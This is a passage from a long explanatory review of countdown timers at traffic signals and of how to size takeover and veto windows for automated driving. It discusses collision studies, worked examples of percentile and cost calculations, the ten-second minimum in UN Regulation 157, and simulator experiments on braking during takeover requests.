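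The analyses conflict on pedestrian collisions. In *The impact of pedestrian countdown signals on pedestrian-motor vehicle collisions*, Richmond, Willan and colleagues found 26% more collisions between pedestrians and vehicles after countdowns were installed, whereas Kapoor and Magesan had found fewer. An earlier analysis of the data Richmond and colleagues used found almost no change, but it did not adjust for season or for trends over time.

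The results may differ partly because the researchers counted different collisions, about 930 a year for Richmond and colleagues and about 300 for Kapoor and Magesan. The rest of the difference probably comes from how each group estimated what would have happened without the countdowns. Richmond and colleagues compared the same intersections before and after installation and adjusted for the trend, so any error in the trend would bias their result. Kapoor and Magesan used a better method, comparing intersections that had countdowns with those still waiting for them, but their estimate for pedestrians is only about twice its standard error. It is unclear from Toronto's records whether the countdowns protected pedestrians.

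Results from the United States are more favourable. The Federal Highway Administration's *Safety Evaluation of Pedestrian Countdown Signals* (2019) covers Charlotte and Philadelphia, with 333 intersections that have countdowns and 733 that don't. Crashes of all kinds fell by 8%, rear-end crashes by 12% and pedestrian crashes by 9%. The fall in pedestrian crashes is 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Crashes that injured or killed somebody did not change detectably.

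An intersection that has just had an unusually high number of crashes will tend to have fewer afterward even if nothing is changed, an effect called regression to the mean. Countdowns installed at such intersections will seem to work even if they do nothing. To correct for this, the American study used a method called empirical Bayes, which combines each intersection's own record with the number of crashes expected at similar intersections. Suppose an intersection had 20 crashes before the countdown was installed, similar ones had 10, and the weights are 0.6 and 0.4. The expected number is then 16. If 15 crashes follow, the improvement is about 6%, not the 25% that a simple before-and-after comparison would give.

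The largest improvement was in Detroit. *Time-series intervention analysis of pedestrian countdown timer effects* (2014) reports that pedestrian crashes at 362 sites fell to about a third of their earlier level as the city introduced countdowns, with little change in a comparison group. The timing is persuasive evidence that the countdowns helped, but the fall is so much larger than in Charlotte and Philadelphia that other changes at the Detroit sites may have contributed.

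In a journal article on the Charlotte and Philadelphia study, Srinivasan, Lan and colleagues blame the conflicting results in earlier research on small samples, regression to the mean, and failure to account for how many people and cars use each intersection. These problems can explain many of the conflicts, but they don't easily explain the one over rear-end crashes, because the Toronto and American studies were both large and found clear effects in opposite directions.

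Drivers may have used the information differently. A driver who sees two seconds left can ease off early instead of braking hard at the yellow, which makes a rear-end crash less likely, but one who sees four seconds left can accelerate, which makes it more likely. The net effect could depend on local driving habits, speeds, and how well the countdown predicts the yellow light. In Toronto it predicted the yellow exactly. Where the light may stay green after the countdown reaches zero, drivers have less reason to speed up.

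Earlier crash levels might also matter. In *Full transparency is not always a good thing* (2014), Kapoor and Magesan report that the countdowns increased collisions most at intersections that had been safe and may have reduced them at the most dangerous ones. They conclude that countdowns could help in cities where crashes are common and do harm where they are rare. This could explain why the results in Toronto and Detroit differed, but a pattern within one city is weak evidence about differences between cities. Regression to the mean could also exaggerate the pattern, since crash counts tend to fall at intersections where they were unusually high and can only rise where they were zero.

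The City of Toronto's *Pedestrian Countdown Timers*, a page for the public, cites American research that found fewer crashes and no negative consequences. Two of the studies of Toronto's own signals found more collisions between cars.

### Countdowns meant for drivers

Some cities add countdowns to traffic lights to show drivers how much time is left on green, red, or both. Studies of these timers usually measure driver behaviour because a handful of intersections has too few crashes to analyse. Researchers record how many drivers enter the intersection at the last moment, how many run the red light, and how long the first car takes to move off when the light turns green.

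A countdown on the green light could help drivers in what traffic engineers call the dilemma zone, where they can neither stop comfortably nor reach the line before red. A car at 60 km/h needs about 63 metres to stop if the driver takes a second to react and brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s², but it covers only 50 metres during a three-second yellow. A driver who is 55 metres away when the light turns yellow is therefore in the dilemma zone. With a countdown, the same driver can start to slow down a few seconds earlier, or speed up.

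*Effects of digital countdown timer on intersection safety and efficiency*, a systematic review of 14 studies, found that green timers reduced red-light running and the dilemma-zone problem. It also found that effects depended on the type of timer, so a result for green timers is weak evidence about red ones.

Less red-light running does not rule out the effect Kapoor and Magesan describe. A driver who accelerates to beat the yellow and hits the car in front has not run a red light, so a study that counts only violations would miss the crash.

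A timer on the red light lets waiting drivers put down their phones and get ready. If the first car moves off one second sooner and cars then follow every two seconds, one extra car gets through for every two green lights. But a driver who sets off exactly at zero may collide with someone who entered late from the side street. A study that measured only delay would not detect this risk.

### A light is not a proposal

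Unlike a decision window, a traffic light does not propose anything that a driver could judge right or wrong, and nobody can veto the change to red. A driver who ignores the countdown still has to obey the light, so these studies can't show whether a countdown makes people approve bad plans or miss good chances to object.

A traffic light also changes for everyone at the intersection, and the harm in Toronto seems to have come from how drivers interacted. When an operator watches a veto timer alone, no one else is reacting to it, so a control room where several people can see the same timer is a closer comparison. A colleague there who sees five seconds left may start preparing for the automation's plan before the person responsible has decided whether to stop it.

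When people know how much time remains, they use that information for their own purposes, which may not be what the designer intended. In Toronto, pedestrians used the countdown to judge whether they could still cross safely, and drivers to judge whether they could still get through. Similarly, a driver in an automated car could use a countdown to prepare for the takeover or to finish one more message.

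Toronto's drivers passed the signals every day, but the increase in collisions still took more than six months to become clear. The simulator experiments with countdowns, in which each person took over only a handful of times, could have missed a habit that takes that long to form, whether helpful or harmful.

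## How the length of a window is set

Designers usually start by measuring how long people take to respond and choosing a window long enough for nearly all of them.

### Covering the slow responders

Suppose the median takeover time is 2.6 seconds and the logarithm of takeover time is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. These figures are invented, but they are close to what simulator experiments find. The average is then 2.9 seconds, and a window of that length would be too short for 40% of drivers. A window long enough for 99% of them would have to be nearly three times the average.

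Those times cover only the start of the response. If the lane ahead is blocked, a driver at 120 km/h who brakes at a steady 4 m/s² has to begin when the obstacle is still 4.2 seconds away at the original speed. Adding this to the takeover time gives the whole window and the distance at which the car must make its request:

| Share of drivers covered | Takeover time | Takeover time plus braking | Distance at 120 km/h |
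|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.6 s | 6.8 s | 226 m |
| 95% | 5.9 s | 10.1 s | 336 m |
| 99% | 8.3 s | 12.5 s | 416 m |
| 99.9% | 12.2 s | 16.4 s | 545 m |

The last step, from 99% to 99.9%, adds almost four seconds and about 130 metres. If the car's sensors can't recognise a blocked lane from that far away, the designer has to accept more late responses, lower the car's speed or build a car that can stop without the driver.

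The higher percentiles are also hard to estimate. An experiment with 30 drivers has a 74% chance of including nobody slower than the true 99th percentile. Researchers can fit a curve to the times and extend it, but the estimate depends heavily on the curve. If the standard deviation of the logarithm of the times is 0.6 instead of 0.5, the 99.9th percentile rises from 12.2 to 16.6 seconds, and 30 drivers are too few to tell the two values apart reliably.

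Which percentile to choose depends on what the errors cost. In Frazier and Yu's model, a person weighs mistakes, missed deadlines and time spent against each other under a deadline that somebody else has set. The designer faces much the same sum but chooses the deadline:

*L* × P(late response) + *E* × P(wrong response) + *c* × (seconds of needless waiting),

where *L* is the cost of a late response, *E* the cost of a wrong one and *c* the cost of each second of waiting. A longer window usually costs something every time. The car has to interrupt the driver's film earlier, or a veto window holds up every sound plan for longer.

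This calculation ignores wrong responses and gives every second of the window the same penalty. With the invented takeover times, and not counting the braking, the best window is 8.3 seconds if one late response is as bad as about 160 seconds of waiting, and 12.2 seconds if it is as bad as 1,800 seconds. Making a late response eleven times as bad therefore lengthens the best window by only about half, so a designer can get a reasonable answer from a rough idea of how bad a late response is compared with waiting.

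The main weakness of the percentile method is that it counts any driver who touches the wheel or the brake as a success, even if the response is wrong. With five seconds to take over, some of the BMW drivers stopped or swerved onto the hard shoulder unnecessarily, but a designer who looked only at their takeover times would have thought five seconds was plenty of time.

### People slow down when they have longer

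Another problem with the percentile method is that takeover times depend on the window the designer is using them to choose. The method treats takeover time as a fixed property of drivers, but in the experiments that Liang and colleagues list, drivers mostly took longer when they had more time. Shahini and others (2023), for example, measured an average of 2.05 seconds with a five-second time budget, 2.45 with eight seconds and 2.60 with ten.

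Sometimes this is only a nuisance. Suppose that the 99th percentile is always 2.8 times the average, as in the invented example. From the response times that Shahini and others measured with a five-second window, a designer would calculate a window of 5.8 seconds, again excluding time for the manoeuvre. Drivers given 5.8 seconds would respond a little more slowly, so the window would have to grow, but repeating the calculation would bring it to a stable length of about 6.3 seconds.

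The BMW drivers took 2.10 seconds on average with a five-second budget and 2.89 seconds with a seven-second budget, by the measure that Liang and colleagues use. If that trend continued, every extra second in the window would add 1.1 seconds to the 99th percentile, so each round of the calculation would produce a longer window and the result would never settle. But the trend must level off. Wu and others (2024) found that the average rose from 2.07 to 3.47 seconds as the budget went from three seconds to 11, but it was 3.08 seconds with a budget of 15.

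Drivers don't need all of the measured time, because they spend some of it looking at the road and some finishing a sentence. A designer can test several windows and count how often the takeover goes badly with each, instead of allowing for all of that time. Liang and colleagues describe a similar test by Li, Wang and others (2021), which compared takeovers that left three, four, five or six seconds before the automation reached its limit. They report that four seconds was the shortest window that kept collisions down to a rate chosen in advance.

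### Ten seconds in Regulation 157

The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping makes this calculation less critical, because it requires the car to cope without the driver. The car must request a takeover early enough for a safe transition. For a planned event, such as a motorway exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it if the driver never responds. For an unplanned event, such as missing lane markings, the car must make the request as soon as it detects the problem.

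The car then keeps driving, and may slow down. Within four seconds it must make the request more insistent and add a warning that the driver can feel, unless the car is standing still. It must wait at least ten seconds after the request started before it begins the minimum risk manoeuvre. The entry for takeover requests in the regulation's list of what the car must indicate to the driver requires escalating warnings, but not a display of the seconds left.

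Ten seconds is therefore the minimum a manufacturer can allow, and the driver can still take over while the car is stopping. At 130 km/h the car travels about 361 metres in ten seconds and another 163 metres while braking at 4 m/s², the most the regulation normally allows in this manoeuvre. Unless it slows down earlier or brakes harder, it must make the request at least 524 metres before the exit. Simulator researchers would count that as a time budget of 14.5 seconds, about twice the seven seconds they have tested most often.

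The paragraph that sets the ten-second window gives no reason for that length. With the invented takeover times, about one driver in 280 would need longer. The car would bring itself to a stop for those drivers, so this rate is less serious than it would be if they crashed.

The ten seconds don't apply in two situations. After a severe failure of the vehicle or the automation, the car may begin the minimum risk manoeuvre at once. When a collision is imminent, it must brake or swerve by itself, however recently it made the request. The car must also be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane from any speed at which the automation operates. It would not depend on the driver to avoid the wreck in the BMW experiment, so the collision rates from such experiments are a doubtful guide to how long this window should be.

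Several other provisions reduce the time that drivers need. When the request starts, the car must shut off any film or game on its own screens, although this doesn't help if the driver is reading a magazine. The car must also keep checking that the driver is able to respond. If it goes 30 seconds without detecting at least two kinds of evidence, such as blinking and head movement, it must warn the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. With the longest delays allowed and a ten-second window, a car would begin to stop 55 seconds after its sleeping driver last seemed awake.

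During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel switches the automation off only if the car can also confirm that the driver is attentive, for instance because the driver is looking at the road or the mirrors. This partly guards against a driver who grabs the wheel just to silence the warning.

These rules come from the version of the regulation that took effect in January 2023. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 4 to the 01 series of amendments* (2025) describes a later amendment, which the UN's vehicle forum adopted. The description covers restarts and lane changes but not the ten seconds.

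*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving systems in June. Countries had six months to object to the draft regulation (United Nations, 2026), so it was not yet in force in October. A further amendment, set out in *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026), would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under the new rules from Regulation 157, including its ten-second minimum.

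### Time available and time required

In a nuclear plant, a fire or leak determines how long operators have to act, and engineers assess whether they can do the job in that time. NUREG-1852, guidance that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 2007 on actions operators take by hand during a fire, compares the time available with the time required. The time required includes noticing the problem, working out what it is, getting to the equipment and operating it. If the time available is longer, the action is feasible. To count as reliable, the action also needs a margin of extra time for whatever the estimate leaves out, such as smoke in a corridor or a crew that is slower than usual. ANSI/ANS-58.8, an American Nuclear Society standard, also sets time criteria for operators' safety-related actions.

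Suppose a tank will run dry in 30 minutes, and the crew needs four minutes to notice, eight to diagnose the fault, six to reach a valve and four to open it. The total is 22 minutes, which leaves a margin of eight. If smoke doubles the walk to 12 minutes, the margin falls to two, and a diagnosis that takes two minutes longer would use it up. The window is the time the tank takes to empty, so the engineers can't simply choose a longer one. They have to move the valve control, install a bigger tank or automate the action.

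A generous margin causes no needless waiting at a plant, since the crew can act as soon as it is ready. It does cost the plant money when people turn out to be too slow, because the plant must then buy equipment. A plant can also time its own trained crews on the actual route to the valve, which a car manufacturer can't do with its customers.

Car designers could still borrow the practice of listing the steps, and ask how long a driver takes to put things down, look up, understand the road and steer. They would then be more likely to notice problems that timing only the first input would miss, such as the driver in Forster and colleagues' experiment who switched the automation off while still holding a magazine.

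### Windows that adapt to the driver

A fixed window long enough for the slowest drivers is too long for most people. Liang and colleagues propose that the car should predict how long this driver will need in this situation and set the window to match:

time budget = takeover time + takeover buffer.

The takeover buffer is the part of the time budget deliberately added beyond the expected takeover time. It allows for errors in the prediction and keeps drivers from feeling too rushed.

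Liang and colleagues estimated how large the buffer should be by taking ten experiments and subtracting the typical takeover time in each from the time budget its researchers had suggested. The takeover time averaged 2.65 seconds and the buffer 6.00 seconds. They conclude that the best buffer can be two to three times the takeover time.

This is thin evidence for a design rule. In eight of the ten experiments, the researchers suggested the longest or only budget they had tested, so the buffer partly depends on which budgets they tested, and some might have suggested longer ones if they had tried them. The calculation also treats three suggested minimums, such as "at least seven seconds", as exact values. The buffers range from 3.9 to 11.9 seconds, and leaving out the largest, from the experiment by Wu and others, lowers the average to 5.3 seconds.

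Liang and colleagues also see some evidence in these data that drivers prefer longer buffers when their takeover times are longer, but it is weak. Across the ten experiments, the correlation between takeover time and buffer is about 0.2, and it disappears without the experiment by Wu and others. The suggested budgets also came from researchers, and mostly reflect how well people drove, not what they preferred. It remains plausible that a driver who is slow to start also needs longer to finish, but this would need testing.

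To set an adaptive window, a system must predict the takeover time before it makes the request. Liang and colleagues regard steering and pedal sensors as well validated for this, and wearable heart-rate monitors as promising but prone to noise. They are less consistent about cameras that track the driver's eyes, describing visual attention as ready for use in their text but as "emerging" and sensitive to poor light in their table. They also list the time budget as an input for predicting takeover time, which is again circular because the prediction is supposed to determine the budget.

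A good prediction could save a useful amount of time. Suppose it explains half the variation in the logarithm of takeover time in the invented example. A typical driver would then need 5.9 seconds instead of 8.3 to cover 99% of takeovers before the manoeuvre begins. A driver with a predicted median of 4.6 seconds, perhaps because they are eating lunch, would get about 10.5 seconds.

The car can adapt the window to the driver only when it has a choice about when to give the alert. If it has known about an exit for an hour, it can alert a slow driver a few seconds earlier with little inconvenience to anybody. If it has just detected a lost load, it has to alert the driver at once and can't give a slow driver extra time. Adaptive windows are therefore most useful between these two cases, when the car detects a problem earlier than most drivers need to hear about it.

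Drivers also lose usable time when the window varies, because they can't learn its length. If, as assumed earlier, people misjudge time by about 15% and want to miss the deadline no more than 1% of the time, they could plan to act at about 6.2 seconds in a fixed window of 8.3 seconds. If the window might be anything from 5.9 to 10.5 seconds and they didn't know which, they would have to plan for the shortest and act at about 4.4 seconds, so a driver who had 10.5 seconds would benefit little from the longer window. A countdown should be more valuable here than with a fixed window, because it shows drivers a length they can't learn through practice.

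Responsibility also becomes harder to settle. Liang and colleagues note that if the time proves too short, the system's design may be at fault rather than the driver. If the car usually allows plenty of time and the driver still crashes, the manufacturer may blame the driver for carelessness, while the driver may reply that the long windows made drivers complacent. They want cars to present the time budget to drivers as an uncertain estimate, and they expect such disputes to depend heavily on recorded data.

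A sensible compromise is to give every driver a fixed minimum window and use predictions only to lengthen it. Drivers could then rely on the minimum, inspectors could check it, and a bad prediction could never leave a driver with less than the minimum. Regulation 157 already allows this, because its ten seconds are a minimum.

### Gaining time in other ways

When the car can predict what is coming, earlier notice is the way to gain time with the least downside. It lowers the risk of a late response and gives the driver longer to look around, which should also reduce wrong responses. The drawback is needless waiting, but a notice that requires no action yet causes very little of it. Staged requests work this way, provided that people do not learn to ignore the early stages.

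The car can also lengthen the window by slowing down. Yao (2021), in *Improving Driver Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, tested this at the University of Tsukuba with 16 drivers, who played Tetris while a simulated car drove itself at 80 km/h. The car beeped to request a takeover seven seconds before it reached a bank of fog, a choice of route or a closed lane. On half of the drives it also began to brake gently, at 1.11 m/s², which would extend the seven seconds to about nine if the braking continued and nobody intervened.

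The braking had no detectable effect on how quickly drivers took over, but they had more time left when they did, and they braked less themselves. At the closed lane, peak sideways acceleration was also lower, by 0.69 m/s² on average. It did not clearly change in the other two situations, and neither did how far drivers turned the wheel.

The braking would have produced some of this improvement even if drivers had behaved in exactly the same way. A driver who took over after three seconds would have had four seconds left without the braking and five with it. Drivers also had less braking left to do. But the extra second was as useful as one gained by reacting faster, and it didn't depend on the driver noticing anything. Many of the drivers said they hadn't felt the car brake.

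On a real road, the vehicles behind have to slow down as well. After nine seconds of this braking, the car would be doing about 44 km/h, which could be dangerous on a motorway where everyone else is doing 80 or more. The method seems useful for gentle braking in the first few seconds, but not for braking all the way to the limit.

Another of Yao's experiments shows why the automation should stay on during the window. All 32 drivers got a beep seven seconds before the same three kinds of event. For half, the automation switched off at once, and for the others it kept driving for a while. Drivers whose automation switched off at once responded much faster but turned the wheel further and swerved harder, while their braking was no different. This supports the suspicion that the students in Du and colleagues' experiment reacted so quickly because nothing was controlling the car until they took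 over.

Training may also reduce wrong responses. In an experiment with 45 people, Yao had some drivers practise calming down, checking the traffic and only then taking over smoothly. Afterwards, these drivers turned the wheel less sharply and kept slightly steadier in their lane. They generally kept up the improvement for a week, which is a short time for a skill that some drivers may need only twice a year.

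A person who needs more time could also ask for it. Suppose a veto window lasts 30 seconds, which is enough for nine plans in ten, and a button adds another 60 seconds. If people press it only when they need to, the average delay is 36 seconds, whereas a fixed 90-second window would delay every plan by 90 seconds. Pressing the button also shows that the person is awake and has noticed the request.

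The button for extra time works only if the situation can wait, which it can't when a car is seven seconds from a crash. People might also press the button out of habit. If they can do so without limit, the veto window turns into management by consent, with the same queue of plans waiting for an answer. A limit of one or two extensions would prevent that, but it would also set a new deadline for the hardest decisions.

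A safer default makes a late response less harmful, but not less likely. Regulation 157 allows automated lane keeping above 60 km/h only if the car can change lanes during the minimum risk manoeuvre, which lets it reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in traffic. By the earlier calculation, making a late response an eleventh as harmful would shorten the best window from 12.2 to 8.3 seconds. The designer could instead keep the longer window so that fewer cars stop at the roadside.

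A safe default might tempt drivers to ignore takeover requests, but the regulation discourages this a little, because once the car has stopped itself, the driver can't use the automation again until the engine is next started. A driver who wakes up confused may still do better to let the car stop than to grab the wheel at nine seconds and steer without looking, so a good default can prevent some wrong responses as well as make late ones less harmful.
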